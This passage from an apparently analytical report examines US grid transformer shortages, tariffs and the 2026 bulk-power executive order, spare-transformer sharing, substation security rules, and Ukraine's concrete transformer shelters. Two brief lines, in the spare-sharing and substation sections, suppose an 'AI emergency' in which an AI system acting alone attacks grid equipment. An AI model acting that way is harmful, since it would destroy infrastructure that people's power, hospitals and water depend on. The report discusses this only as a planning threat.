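The journal *Cell Reports Sustainability* published the study in November 2026. Tuddenham's press account of the published version reports shortfalls of almost 15 percent for transformers and 30 percent for other equipment, rising to 25 and 36 percent with a trade disruption. The transformer figures match the preprint, but in the preprint 28.5 and 36.2 percent are the shortfalls for all equipment, including transformers. Excluding transformers leaves a shortfall of about 78 percent for other equipment under high growth and 76 percent with a trade disruption. The press account probably presents the totals as figures for other equipment, which makes that shortage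 look much milder than it is in the model.

In the preprint, data centers and vehicle chargers together account for 42 GVA of the shortfall, or about 15 percent. Tuddenham also reports that data centers could account for up to two-thirds of it, but the preprint's 67 percent figure is the share of the equipment needed by data centers and chargers that would go unsupplied. Data centers would account for more of the shortfall if the count included the power plants and grid transformers that serve them, but the preprint doesn't calculate this.

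### Metal is not the same as factory output

The study's main limitation is that it uses metal supply as a proxy for factory output. Its model leaves out test bays, winders and production slots. It shows no shortage in 2025 or 2026, although buyers in 2025 waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer and Wood Mackenzie put the American shortfall at 30 percent. So factory capacity is already limiting supply in years when the model shows surplus copper. Yao and Dvorkin acknowledge that real deployment may be more constrained than their results suggest, and present their numbers as scenarios rather than forecasts.

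The model is also too broad to capture the risk at the Pennsylvania mill. It treats steel as one material, with about 79 percent coming from the United States in 2030. That makes the supply look fairly safe, but core steel is a tiny part of the market. Recycling is unlikely to help much in the short term, because ordinary remelting destroys the crystal alignment that makes core steel useful.

Some of the numbers fit large transformers poorly. At 1,030 tons per GVA, a 300-MVA transformer would contain about 309 tons of steel, but the typical one in the Department of Energy's 2014 review weighs about 170 tons in total. Small transformers, which use more metal for their capacity, probably raise the average. The copper figures are harder to explain. At the preprint's rate, the 631.5 GVA of grid transformers supplied in the model's high-growth case in 2030 would need about 42,000 tons of copper,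 but the preprint lists only 9,200 tons for all equipment that year. Unless those figures measure different things, reporting the percentages to decimal places overstates their reliability.

The study is still a useful warning that more factories might not be enough. A country could build them and train the coil winders, then find that it had too little copper or steel to run the factories at full speed.

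### Competing with data centers

A data center needs its own transformers, the utility needs more for the substations and lines that serve it, and any power plant built to supply it needs step-up transformers too. By the study's ratios, a data center that draws one gigawatt needs 1.25 GVA of its own transformers. A gigawatt of new generation to supply it would need another 3.35 GVA for step-up and transmission, equal to about eleven 300-MVA units. These ratios are national averages, and a data center beside its own power plant would need less.

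In the model, grid transformers get the metal first, but in a real market the seller chooses the customer. Tuddenham quotes Dvorkin as saying that transformers will go first to "whoever can pay the highest premium." A company with an idle data center loses revenue every month, so it can afford to pay extra for an early slot. A utility that wants to replace a vulnerable but working transformer usually has to persuade a regulator that its customers should pay, so it will often be outbid. An AI boom can therefore delay hardening even if nobody decides that hardening matters less.

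Data centers also help to pay for new factories. Without their orders, Hitachi Energy might not be building plants in Mississippi and Virginia, and both could serve utilities later. If data center demand fell, cancellations would free production slots at short notice, and a utility could take one if it already had a finished specification and approved funding.

### Tariffs and the August 2026 order

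The United States imports most of its transformers, mainly from Mexico and China, and makes the rest, according to Reason's *Trump Promised Lower Electricity Bills. His Trade War Could Drive Them Higher* (2025). The article does not separate large power transformers from small ones. After the United States expanded its tariffs in August 2025, an executive at Hammond Power Solutions, a North American transformer maker, said the changes had added complexity and cost.

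Tariffs give companies a reason to build factories in the United States, but buyers pay the higher prices immediately, while new factories take about three years. Tariffs on metals and components also raise costs for the American plants they are supposed to help. Utilities can still import transformers at a higher price, so tariffs hurt hardening mainly by making it more expensive. If prices rose 25 percent, a fixed budget would buy a fifth fewer transformers.

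An import ban could affect supply more. On August 26, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14421, which is numbered 14420 in some early accounts. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), covers equipment for the high-voltage grid, including substation transformers, circuit breakers and protective relays. It includes transmission lines of 69,000 volts or more but excludes local distribution.

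The order blocks the purchase or installation of foreign equipment only if the Secretary of Energy finds both a link to a "covered foreign entity" and an undue risk, such as sabotage, remote interference or a disruption of supply. Covered entities include countries under US arms embargoes or sanctions and companies they control, and the secretary can add others. PV Tech's *Trump bans foreign power equipment over national security risks* (2026) counts 24 countries, of which China matters most. A transformer from South Korea or Mexico would normally remain legal, but a critical component or piece of software from a covered supplier could bring it under the order. Utilities may therefore have to trace parts back through several suppliers before buying.

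The security case is strong for equipment with electronics and remote access. The order warns of hidden access built into equipment. An attacker who found the same weakness in hundreds of relays could use it at many substations at once. The order also says that relying on foreign suppliers could leave the country without equipment if trade broke down. But excluding those suppliers before American factories can replace them creates part of that shortage now.

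How much supply the order removes depends on rules that the Department of Energy has yet to write. The department asked for comments by about October 9, and the rules are due around December 24, 2026, according to McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026). The department does not appear to have issued any by early December. Two other law firms, Jones Day (*Federal Actions Banning Foreign Grid Equipment Cause Uncertainty for Energy Infrastructure Projects*, 2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), warn that the uncertainty could slow projects in the meantime. A similar order in May 2020 had that effect. POWER magazine's *Mixed Reactions on Looming DOE NOPR for Bulk Power System Security* describes "crippling uncertainty" about buying components, and the department missed its deadline for those rules.

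Industry groups support the aim but want restrictions based on what equipment can do rather than where it comes from (Trabish, 2026, *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*). Manufacturers have also asked how the rules will treat software whose origin is hard to establish (Walton, 2026, *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*). For transformers, the industry's approach seems better. A transformer's steel, copper and oil cannot receive commands from abroad, but its monitoring and control electronics might. Letting utilities buy foreign transformers and fit them with trusted electronics would remove most of the risk of remote sabotage and restrict supply less than a ban based on origin, although it would not reduce dependence on foreign factories.

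The order also lets the secretary require owners to disconnect or replace risky equipment already on the grid. The secretary must first consider reliability and whether secure replacements are available, and can phase in the work. Owners would still have to join the factory queue for each replacement transformer.

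## Can spare transformers cover the wait?

A utility that already owns a suitable spare transformer can skip the factory queue. If the spare fits the old foundation, the utility also avoids most of the engineering and permitting. It still has to move the spare, refill it with oil, test it and connect it. This takes two months or more by conventional methods, according to *Recovery Transformer (RecX)*, a summary from the research arm of the US Department of Homeland Security. In a 2012 demonstration, the same work took less than six days. Spares can cover the wait when transformers fail one at a time, but a stock sized for ordinary failures would run out quickly if an attacker destroyed dozens.

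### What a spare has to match

A spare must have the right voltage on both sides. Its capacity is more flexible, because a smaller transformer will still work if the utility limits the load.

A spare transformer's impedance affects both the current in a short circuit and how the spare shares load with other transformers. A transformer with 5 percent impedance lets through up to about 20 times its rated current in a short circuit, while one with 10 percent lets through up to about 10 times. If the spare's impedance is too low, the fault current may be more than the circuit breakers can interrupt. Impedance also determines how transformers connected in parallel divide the load. If a 100-MVA spare with 5 percent impedance runs in parallel with a 100-MVA transformer with 10 percent, the spare carries twice as much load. It reaches its limit when the other is half loaded, so the pair can deliver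 150 MVA instead of 200.

The spare also has to fit the site and its existing connections, and it has to get there. GAO's *Electricity Grid* (2023), a report from the US Congress's audit agency, describes a 275-mile move by truck that cost more than $400,000. One large utility had bought its own trailer for over $1 million and had two custom rail cars, but both rail cars were out for repairs when the auditors visited. Rail spurs and bridges along the route have to stay strong enough for the load, even if decades pass between moves.

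The largest transformers need special rail cars called Schnabel cars, and GAO counted 10 serving the American electrical industry in April 2023. The Department of Energy's earlier count of about 30 was for all of North America. If each round trip took three weeks, 10 cars could deliver about 14 transformers a month. After a large attack, some sites could be waiting for a rail car even though a spare transformer was available.

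### The 2012 demonstration

American utilities identified the need for a mobile spare transformer after the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to T&D World's *Recovery Transformer Program Produces EHV Replacement Prototype*. Detailed design of the Recovery Transformer, or RecX, began in 2008. The manufacturer ABB worked on it with Homeland Security and the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organization. In 2010 CenterPoint Energy, a Houston utility, agreed to host the RecX test.

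Large grids carry power in three phases, on separate wires, and a conventional transformer often handles all three in one tank. RecX consists of three smaller single-phase transformers, which are easier to move. Electronic Design's *June News* describes each as a 200 MVA unit that links 345,000-volt and 138,000-volt lines, so the set can handle 600 MVA.

In March 2012, trucks carried the transformers in convoys from ABB's factory in St. Louis to a substation near Houston, roughly 800 miles away. Crews worked around the clock to unload and reassemble them, and fitted the cooling systems, oil reservoirs and bushings. The transformers were running by March 17, according to Electronic Design's *DHS Successfully Tests Rapid Recovery Transformers*.

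That article puts the time saved at about 75 percent. Six days is about 90 percent less than two months, so the two claims must be based on different baselines or different steps. The demonstration still showed that a crew can install a very large transformer in about a week if the transformer is designed for quick transport.

The RecX test was easier than a real emergency would be. The team had known the destination for about two years, the roads and phones were working, and there was only one site to repair. Ten damaged sites would need ten times as many trailers and crews, or more time. RecX also works with only one pair of voltages.

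The project ended in March 2013, according to the Department of Energy's *Addressing Security and Reliability Concerns of Large Power Transformers*. The plan was to leave the prototype running in CenterPoint's grid, so it was no longer available as a spare. No federal fleet seems to have followed, and ten years later GAO was still asking utilities what they thought of a federal inventory.

### Transformers that suit several sites

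A spare is more useful if it can replace several different transformers. On September 3, 2021, engineers from GE and its partner Prolec GE switched on what they called the first flexible large power transformer, at a substation in Columbia, Mississippi. It takes in about 161,000 volts and can deliver 57,500, 69,000 or 80,500 volts. Operators can also adjust its impedance between about 4.3 and 9.3 percent while it is running (Ndiaye, 2022, *Design, Deployment, and Characterization of the World's First Flexible Large Power Transformer*). The protective relays need settings that match the new impedance to detect faults, so the team built a system that updates them automatically.

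The project cost about $3 million, and the Department of Energy paid about $2.4 million of that. The goal was a transformer no more than 20 percent larger and heavier than a conventional one. The increase would be a small drawback once the transformer was installed, but it could complicate road transport, since the replacement for a 170-ton transformer could weigh up to 204 tons.

The prototype had run for four months when Ndiaye reported the results. Its peak load was 41 MVA, well below its maximum of 100 MVA, so the test did not show how it performs under sustained heavy use. The prototype is also at the very bottom of the size range for large power transformers. Prolec GE was planning a commercial product, but a flexible spare for the 345,000-volt grid would be much larger.

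Federal work on new transformer designs has been slow. In December 2024 the Department of Energy selected nine projects on flexible transformers and other new types, with more than $20 million in total funding. According to Pereira, the department was still negotiating the awards in April 2026.

Utilities can get some of the same benefit by buying fewer designs, but this is slow too. One utility told GAO that it took about 15 years to complete a long-term purchase contract because its staff found it hard to agree on specifications. The utility ended up with fewer types of transformer and fewer kinds of spare parts to keep.

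### Who keeps the spares

Most of the utilities GAO interviewed keep some spare equipment. A "cold" spare sits in storage, while a "hot" spare is connected and running even though the grid can work without it. Some utilities could also take a transformer from a less important substation. A spare kept beside the transformer it backs up is quick to install, but the same fire or attack could destroy both.

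Cost is the main obstacle. Utilities told GAO that a large power transformer can cost up to $10 million, and some said they could not afford a spare even for units that the wider grid depends on. Larger utilities had won regulators' permission to charge customers for some, but not all, of their spares. Prices rose roughly 40 percent after inflation between 2020 and 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers*, so a budget that only kept pace with inflation would buy about 29 percent fewer spares in 2024 than in 2020.

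Sharing spare transformers reduces the cost to each utility. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities, runs the Spare Transformer Equipment Program (STEP). Members must keep a set number of transformers and hand them over if another member needs them after an attack. Grid Assurance, a subscription company, owns spares, stores them in secure warehouses and plans their transport in advance.

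| Arrangement | When a utility can use it | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Utility's own stock | Whenever it chooses | Common, but many small utilities have no large spares |
| STEP | After a terrorist attack and a presidential emergency declaration | 57 owners in March 2023 |
| SpareConnect, the institute's contact network | When another owner agrees to help | 120 owners in March 2023 |
| RESTORE, run by a forum of transmission companies | After a disaster or attack that cuts off customers or destabilizes the grid | 18 companies in October 2022 |
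| Grid Assurance | After an attack, solar storm, earthquake or similar event that the subscriber declares | 31 companies in parts of 28 states in March 2023 |
| Federal reserve | Never created | Department of Energy advised against it in 2017 |
| Virtual reserve | When lead times become unacceptable | Proposed in 2024, apparently not created |

STEP's trigger could be a problem in an AI emergency because officials might not know for days whether a terrorist group, a foreign state or an AI system acting alone had caused the damage, and a formal finding of terrorism could take longer. Grid Assurance's subscribers declare a qualifying event themselves, and the qualifying events include cyberattacks and electromagnetic pulses, so it seems better suited to an attack whose source is unknown.

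Most small utilities don't take part in these programs. None of the cooperatives or city-owned utilities that GAO interviewed had joined one. Some worried about cost and paperwork, and others had never heard of the programs. Some of these utilities may own substations whose loss would spread outages well beyond their own customers. Several of the utilities suggested a federal stock of mobile substations, which travel on flatbed trailers, as a stopgap. Mobile substations would be more useful to a town than to a transmission line, because their transformers can be very different from the largest ones.

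In 2015, Congress asked the Department of Energy for a plan for a federal reserve of spare transformers. A team led by Oak Ridge National Laboratory did the technical analysis, and the department's 2017 report recommended relying on voluntary industry programs and existing reliability standards. A 2021 law required an assessment of a transformer inventory by May 2022, but the department had not finished it by July 2023. GAO recommended that the department write two plans, one for fixing the supply chain and one for helping utilities join sharing programs. In May 2026, GAO still listed both recommendations as open. The department was developing a website on interchangeable equipment but gave no date for it.

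Grid planners have begun to ask what happens when no spare exists. In May, PJM (2026), which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, asked transmission owners how they would replace transformers and other equipment with long lead times. PJM will simulate how the grid would perform without that equipment. The simulations should show which missing spares matter most, but the request does not require anyone to buy spares.

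### How large a pool needs to be

An illustrative example shows why sharing works so well for ordinary failures. Twenty utilities each own 10 transformers, and all 200 are interchangeable. Each transformer has a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, and a new one takes 2.5 years to arrive. The utilities order a replacement whenever they use a spare. With *N* transformers, a yearly failure rate *f* and a wait of *L* years, the average number on order is

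$$m = N f L = 200 \times 0.01 \times 2.5 = 5$$

If failures are independent, the chance that a pool of *S* spares is empty when the next transformer fails is

$$P = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{S-1} \frac{e^{-m} m^k}{k!}$$

For a utility on its own, *N* is 10 and *m* is 0.25.

| Arrangement | Total spares | Chance that a failure finds no spare |
|---|---|---|
| Each utility keeps one | 20 | 22% |
| Each utility keeps two | 40 | 2.6% |
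| All 20 share a pool | 10 | 3.2% |

The shared pool gives almost the same protection as two spares per utility but needs a quarter as many transformers. A shorter factory wait would reduce the number needed even further. If replacements took one year, a pool of six would be empty less than 2 percent of the time.

An attack breaks the assumption that failures are independent. If attackers destroyed 30 of the 200 transformers in one night, the pool of 10 would have about five in storage, because the other five are usually on order. Five sites could be running again within days or weeks, but the other 25 would have to wait for the factory to build replacements.

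The utilities would need about 40 spares to cover that attack as well. At $10 million each, the extra 30 would cost $300 million. But the utilities would own the same total if each kept two for itself. A utility's own spares can therefore contribute to a national defense if it has agreed to share them and other utilities can use them.

The example overstates how well spares would cover failures because it treats all 200 transformers as interchangeable. Factories build most large designs only once, so a real pool consists of many small ones, each with its own chance of running out. Flexible and standard designs help by letting each spare replace more kinds of transformer.

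### Would a reserve make the shortage worse?

Utilities and manufacturers told GAO that federal buying would put more pressure on the market and could raise prices and lead times. Their concern is reasonable, because if a factory builds 40 transformers a year and the government orders 20 at once for a reserve, everyone who orders afterward waits six months longer.

The National Infrastructure Advisory Council's proposed virtual reserve is designed to avoid this. The government would buy no transformers at first and would start only when factories were using less than a set share of their capacity, much as farm price supports respond to low prices. It would store the most common types near ports, waterways or railways, and release them when lead times grew too long. Utility Dive reported that the council kept the proposal in its final report.

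Even if the government had adopted the plan immediately, it would probably have bought very few transformers so far, because factories have been full. The virtual reserve protects manufacturers from a slump and could buy transformers cheaply if data center orders collapsed, but it is a poor way to prepare for an emergency that might arrive during a boom. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Over $230 Million Funding Opportunity to Strengthen America's Grid* (2026) instead offers money for domestic manufacturing, which could shorten future queues but doesn't create a stock of spares.

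Staged orders would do less harm than one large purchase. If the government ordered four transformers a year from the same factory, the first batch would delay later customers by about five weeks. If the factory never increased its output, the delay would still reach six months after five years, but steady orders give it a reason to expand. Several manufacturers told the National Infrastructure Advisory Council that firm long-term commitments would make expansion easier to justify, and that European utilities were already committing to orders 5 to 10 years ahead.

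A reserve that rotated its stock would add to factory demand only while it was first being filled. After that, it would sell its older transformers to utilities for ordinary projects and replace them with new ones. Each sale would save a utility from placing its own order, so the replacements would take up no extra factory slots. This works only if the reserve holds designs that utilities want for everyday use.

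Standard designs could also offset some of the initial purchase. One large manufacturer told the council that more standardization could raise output at its existing plants by "a significant factor." If repeating one design let the factory in the example build 44 transformers a year instead of 40, it could supply four to the reserve without delaying other customers' orders.

So the objection is a good argument against a sudden bulk purchase but a weak one against a small, steady order for a few standard designs. Some delay to other buyers would be worth accepting, since a late transformer for a new project usually does much less harm than a missing one in a long blackout.

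Even so, a transformer ordered in December 2026 with the average 128-week wait would arrive around May 2029. Until then, any national pool would have to consist mainly of spares that utilities already own or have on order. Some utility officials suggested to GAO that the government compile a national list of those spares and that federal power agencies store privately owned ones securely on their land, neither of which would require manufacturing new transformers.

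## How long does it take to protect a substation from physical attack?

Spare transformers would run out quickly if an attack destroyed dozens, so it makes sense to protect the ones already in place. A crew can often build a protective wall in months, without waiting for a transformer factory. Deciding which sites need protection, and who pays, has taken much longer. In the United States, the deadline for utilities to write security plans came three years after a 2013 shooting at a California substation. Three years after Russia began mass strikes on Ukraine's grid in 2022, Ukraine had connected 69 large transformers inside concrete shelters but had not finished any of the stronger shelters it had designed to stop missiles.

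### From Metcalf to a written plan

On April 16, 2013, unidentified attackers shot at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and damaged 17 transformers. Operators routed power around the site and avoided a major blackout, but repairs took almost a month.

Two organizations had to act before utilities had to respond. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can order NERC to write a standard and can approve it, but cannot write one itself, according to POWER. FERC ordered a physical security standard on March 7, 2014, and approved it as CIP-014-1 on November 20 (FERC's *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014)). The approval took effect on January 26, 2015, according to FERC's *Order No. 802* (2014), and the standard applied from the start of October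 2015, as the law firm VNF had expected.

By that day, companies that own transmission lines had to work out which of their substations and control centers were critical. An independent party then had 90 days to check the assessment. The owner had 120 days after that to write a security plan, and an outside reviewer had another 90 days to examine the plan. Together, these periods give the latest dates by which each step was due:

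| Latest date | Step | Time since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| March 7, 2014 | FERC orders a standard | 11 months |
| November 20, 2014 | FERC approves it | 19 months |
| October 1, 2015 | Owners finish their first risk assessments | 29 months |
| End of December 2015 | Independent check of the assessments | 32 months |
| End of April 2016 | Owners finish their security plans | 36 months |
| End of July 2016 | Outside review of the plans | 39 months |
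| No date set | Owners finish walls and barriers | – |

The standard lets owners set the final deadline, the date for carrying out each plan. Texas RE, which monitors compliance in Texas, tells utilities in its briefings that they must do this "according to the timeline specified in the physical security plan(s)." An owner that schedules a wall for five years from now can comply by meeting that schedule. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a site that needs a new control building will take longer than one that needs cameras. But a completed plan does not count toward coverage, and the standard gives the public no way to tell how many critical sites have working protection installed.

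The standard also covers few of the tens of thousands of substations in the United States. A site counts as critical only if losing it could destabilize the wider grid, split it apart or start a cascade of failures. The first version required the instability to be "widespread." FERC had that word removed in July 2015 (Balch's *FERC Approves Reliability Standard CIP-014-2* (2015)), which made it harder to exclude a substation on the grounds that the instability would stay local.

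### After Moore County

On December 3, 2022, gunfire disabled two substations in Moore County, North Carolina. About 42,000 people lost power for several days, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Substation attacks on the rise, but NERC advises against security rules*. RTO Insider's *NERC Says Changes Coming to Physical Security Standards* puts the number at around 45,000 customers. The outage was much worse than after the attack at Metcalf, which damaged a more important substation, because the grid at Metcalf had other routes for the power. Losing the Moore County substations did not threaten the wider grid.

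Within weeks, FERC ordered NERC to review the standard. In its April 2023 report, NERC advised against setting minimum security requirements for substations like the two in Moore County. It found no evidence that wider criteria would identify additional critical substations, according to Utility Dive, though it saw a need for further study given the rise in attacks. In a presentation published by FERC, NERC's chief executive said that industry groups would write a voluntary security guide for sites outside the standard.

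NERC's finding offers limited reassurance because it depends on how "critical" is defined. If a site is critical only when its loss would destabilize the wider grid, few smaller substations will qualify. That definition leaves out the harm to a town that loses its hospital and water pumps for days. It may also miss the danger of losing many minor substations at once, which a coordinated attack in an AI emergency could plausibly cause. But minimum requirements for every substation would spread money and crews over tens of thousands of sites. A sensible compromise would extend the requirements to substations that serve many people and have no alternative supply.

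The Secure the Grid Coalition (2023), an advocacy group, proposed a different change, asking FERC to base the choice of critical sites on the computer models that regional grid operators use to plan and run the system.

NERC began rewriting CIP-014 in June 2023. Two years later the new version was on its third draft and facing another ballot, according to NERC's *CIP-014-4* (2025). Texas RE's 2026 briefing still uses the previous version, CIP-014-3. Under the first version, security plans were due 17 months after FERC's approval. If FERC approved a new version in January 2027 and the same schedule applied, newly covered sites would need a plan by about June 2028, but they would still have no deadline for building a wall.

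### What crews can build

Cameras and sensors can alert guards or police, but they don't stop bullets. Solid walls hide equipment from view and can stop gunfire. Fire walls between transformers can keep a fire in one from damaging the next, as happened at North Hyde when a fire spread. Netting can stop some small drones, but heavier drones require concrete. None of these measures protects against an electromagnetic pulse.

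Utilities rarely publish installation times. Apart from the Ukrainian target in the last row, the times below are rough estimates for one site once the design, permits and materials are ready.

| Measure | Time on site | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and sensors | Weeks to a few months | Cabling, and arranging for someone to watch the alarms |
| Wall around the site | 2–6 months | Foundations, buried cables and drainage |
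| Barrier or fire wall beside a transformer | 1–3 months | Switching off the transformer so that crews can work safely |
| Netting against small drones | Weeks to a few months | Supports strong enough for wind and ice |
| Concrete shelter, small substation | 3 months (Ukrainian target) | Design, cooling and access for repairs |

Waiting to switch equipment off can delay a protective barrier more than the concrete work does. Utilities prefer to take large transformers out of service in spring and autumn, when demand is low, so a crew that misses one season may have to wait months for the next. The barrier must also leave room for air to cool the transformer and for workers to replace it.

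Building a wall still takes much less time than installing a new transformer. If engineering takes three months, permits and materials take four, and construction takes three, the utility finishes in 10 months, compared with 41 for the earlier project that needed a new transformer. But a large American utility with 40 critical sites and enough crews to wall eight a year would need more than five years to wall them all.

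### Ukraine's three levels of protection

Russia began mass strikes on Ukraine's grid in October 2022. In December the Ukrainian government told the military's General Staff and the emergency service to draw up standard designs and a list of the most important substations. In summer 2023 it assigned the protection of 63 substations to Ukrenergo, the state company that runs the transmission grid, and 22 to the Restoration Agency, which mainly builds roads and other public works. The fullest public account is *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), an investigation by the news site Business Censor that draws on a parliamentary commission's report.

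| Level | What crews build | What it should stop | Progress by October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Large sandbags and gabions, which are wire cages filled with stone or earth | Flying fragments | Installed on Ukrenergo's key equipment |
| II | Concrete structures around large transformers | Attack drones | 69 transformers moved in and connected |
| III | Much larger permanent structures | Direct hits by single missiles | None finished |

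Ukraine reserved concrete protection for autotransformers, a compact type of transformer that links high-voltage lines, because they are the hardest equipment to replace. A substation can cover dozens of hectares, so nobody planned to enclose a whole one. Power plants are even harder to enclose. Serhii Sukhomlyn, the head of the Restoration Agency, estimated that one large thermal plant would take about five years.

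Ukrenergo started building the drone shelters in the second half of 2023. By October 2025, it had connected 44 transformers inside them, was connecting two more and still building protection for another 42. The Restoration Agency had connected 25, one of which was later destroyed, and had six still to finish. Together they had connected 69 of the 119 transformers, or 58 percent, three years after the strikes began.

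The Restoration Agency gave a more favorable figure, saying that the main construction work was complete for 38 critical elements, each 95 to 100 percent ready. Some of those elements may not be transformers, and a nearly finished shelter doesn't add to coverage until crews have moved the transformer in and reconnected it.

By the end of 2024, the missile shelters were on average less than a quarter complete, and even the drone shelters were less than three-quarters complete, according to *Реалізація експериментального проекту із захисту критичної інфраструктури паливно-енергетичного сектору* (2025), an audit by Ukraine's Accounting Chamber (Рахункова палата). The government had already halted work on most of the missile shelters that summer because foreign partners would not pay for an expensive, untested design. The agency later put individual sites at 10 to 56 percent complete.

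### How many transformers have protection now

In October 2025, the government set aside 6 billion hryvnias, about $140 million at the time, for shelters at more than 100 regional substations and 15 railway ones. Regional companies had done little until then because the regulator had not allowed them to charge customers for shelters, which left them without the money or the legal authority to build them. Sukhomlyn said crews would finish within three months.

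A year later, Energy Minister Denys Shmyhal told parliament that 235 transformers had drone shelters (*С сентября энергетика подверглась 350 ударам*, a 2026 news report). In November, Serhii Nahorniak, a member of parliament's energy committee, said only a third of Ukrenergo's large transformers were enclosed in concrete (*Лише третина трансформаторів у саркофагах*, also 2026).

The two statements are probably compatible. Nahorniak counted 84 substations, each with two or three large transformers and sometimes more. At two or three each, a third of the transformers would be 56 to 84. The minister's total presumably includes many smaller transformers in regional and railway networks. If so, Ukraine added small shelters quickly in 2026 but made less progress on the main grid, where Ukrenergo had promised to finish the remaining key substations by midyear. Nahorniak also said that Ukrenergo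 had built underground housing for protective relays at only three of the 84 substations, although all of them needed it.

None of 26 small shelters planned in the Kyiv region was complete by mid-November 2026, according to *Мільярди освоїли, а захист не побудували* (Дуніна, 2026). The builders had missed three deadlines, most recently October 1. They reported an average of 55 percent completion, but signed records covered work worth only 15 percent of the total cost. The budget averaged about 69 million hryvnias per shelter, close to the 60 to 63 million in most of the contracts with the three-month target. That target was a poor forecast for a whole program, though it may have been realistic for a well-run site.

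### Do the shelters work?

The drone shelters seem to work well. By October 2025, the parliamentary commission had found one case of a missile breaking through a finished shelter and destroying the transformer inside. Several other transformers were lost in late 2024 at sites where crews had not finished building the shelters. The Restoration Agency said its shelters had withstood strikes at more than 14 substations.

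In October 2026, Shmyhal reported only one ballistic missile hit on protected equipment in the previous six months. In August he had said that damage at protected sites now took a week to repair instead of months (ZN.ua's *Допомагає навіть після прильоту балістики*). If a week is typical, a shelter is worth having even when it doesn't stop all the damage, because a week without a transformer is far easier to manage than waiting two years or more for a new one.

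But these figures come mostly from officials responsible for the program, and a low number of hits does not measure a shelter's strength. Nahorniak said that Russia had stopped trying to break the concrete and was striking transformers without concrete shelters. Between September and late October 2026, Russia hit more than 800 pieces of grid and power plant equipment, and Ukraine lost about 350 of them (LB.ua's *Шмигаль* (2026)). Protecting half the transformers may prevent much less than half the damage if the attacker can strike the other half instead. Each new shelter should bring more benefit as the attacker runs out of easy targets, which is a reason to finish a program rather than stop partway.

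### What the shelters cost

Ukrenergo paid an average of up to about 120 million hryvnias (roughly $3 million) for each drone shelter, while the Restoration Agency paid between 200 million and 500 million (about $5 million to $12 million). American utilities have reported paying up to $10 million for a large transformer, so Ukrenergo's price looks like good value, but the agency's most expensive shelters may cost more than the equipment inside. They could still be worthwhile, because a utility that loses a transformer has to wait for the factory to deliver a new one, however much it can spend.

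The missile shelters were much more expensive. The agency signed contracts worth 98 billion hryvnias for missile shelters at 22 substations, and 19 billion for drone shelters at the same number of substations. The extra money for each site could have paid for about 30 drone shelters at Ukrenergo's price. With hindsight, Ukraine should have built one missile shelter as a test and spent the rest of the money on finishing the drone shelters.

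The parliamentary commission concluded that Ukrenergo's prices were close to market rates, while the agency's were three to four times higher. The difference remains. Nahorniak said in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Price of concrete shelter for Kyiv power site surges to $10M* (2026) that the cost of protecting one Ukrenergo site near Kyiv had risen from 88 million to 420 million hryvnias.

### Why it still took years

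Emergency powers let the Restoration Agency hire contractors without open bidding. One contractor could design a shelter, arrange the expert review and build it (Komersant Ukrainian's *Protection of Ukraine's energy facilities is incomplete* (2025)). This probably saved time at the start. By October 2025, the agency had connected 81 percent of its transformers, while Ukrenergo had connected only half of those on its much longer list.

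The shortcuts also removed checks that might have prevented later delays. The Accounting Chamber found that nobody had worked out at the start how many people and how much material and money the program needed, or who was responsible for what. Auditors also found inflated prices and contractors with no experience in this kind of work. In the Kyiv region, builders started without finished designs, and the General Staff later judged that some of the projects did not account for the threat from drones.

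Funding was unreliable, but a lack of cash cannot explain all of the delay. The agency's program had a budget of 35.9 billion hryvnias for 2023 and 2024, received almost 30 billion, and spent only 18.7 billion.

Corruption may explain some of the delay. Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau released recordings from July 2025 in which people discuss a contract to protect substations at nuclear plants and decide to wait another month for a more lucrative offer. By mid-2026, the agencies audited by the Accounting Chamber had carried out four of the ten recommendations it was tracking and begun the other six (Рахункова палата's *Доповнення до інформаційного повідомлення*).

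Ukrenergo instead had to deal with military requirements that changed as Russian tactics changed. The company and the emergency service also did not agree on a single list of safety requirements until August 2024, almost two years after the first mass strikes. A country at peace could settle a basic design, a list of sites and the fire rules in advance for very little money. It would still have to update them, but crews could start pouring concrete months sooner.

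Public attention also faded. Oleksandr Kharchenko, director of Ukraine's Energy Research Centre, told Business Censor that "almost everyone relaxed" after a winter in which the country largely avoided power cuts. The pressure to prepare returned late. *Russia keeps striking Ukraine's energy system* (Helme, 2026) reports that plans to prepare energy and other services for the next winter were only 47 percent complete on September 1. If a country at war can lose interest after one good winter, a peacetime program that depends on constant alarm will probably not last.

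American utilities should be able to protect each site faster than this, because stopping gunfire takes a much lighter structure than stopping a drone packed with explosives. But they would have to work without martial law, and the dates after Metcalf suggest that rules and reviews could easily take up the time saved on construction.

### Donated equipment

Ukraine has needed replacements for burned transformers as well as shelters. Ukrenergo raised €725 million from foreign partners, including about €312 million for shelters, and put some of the rest toward a reserve of equipment. It therefore has autotransformers ready to install, but most regional companies have very little in stock.

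ZN.ua reported in August 2026 that distribution hubs had sent out almost 6,000 tons of equipment that year, including generators, boilers and transformers. That is the weight of only about 35 large transformers of 170 tons each, so most of the aid must be smaller equipment. This equipment can keep hospitals and heating systems running, but it cannot replace the main links in the grid. Donors also have few large transformers that fit, because much of Ukraine's grid runs at 330,000 volts, while 400,000 is more usual in the rest of Europe.

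Neither Ukraine nor its donors seem to publish how long donated transformers take to arrive. Used ones at least avoid the factory queue.

Having a transformer available does not guarantee a quick repair. According to the Kyiv Independent, Ukraine's audit service found that Centrenergo, a state-owned power company, did not take delivery of a replacement for a transformer destroyed in an attack for more than six months. The replacement was available and had passed the safety checks, and the reason for the delay was unclear. Installation began only as the weather turned cold.

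## Why is so little of the grid protected against electromagnetic pulse?

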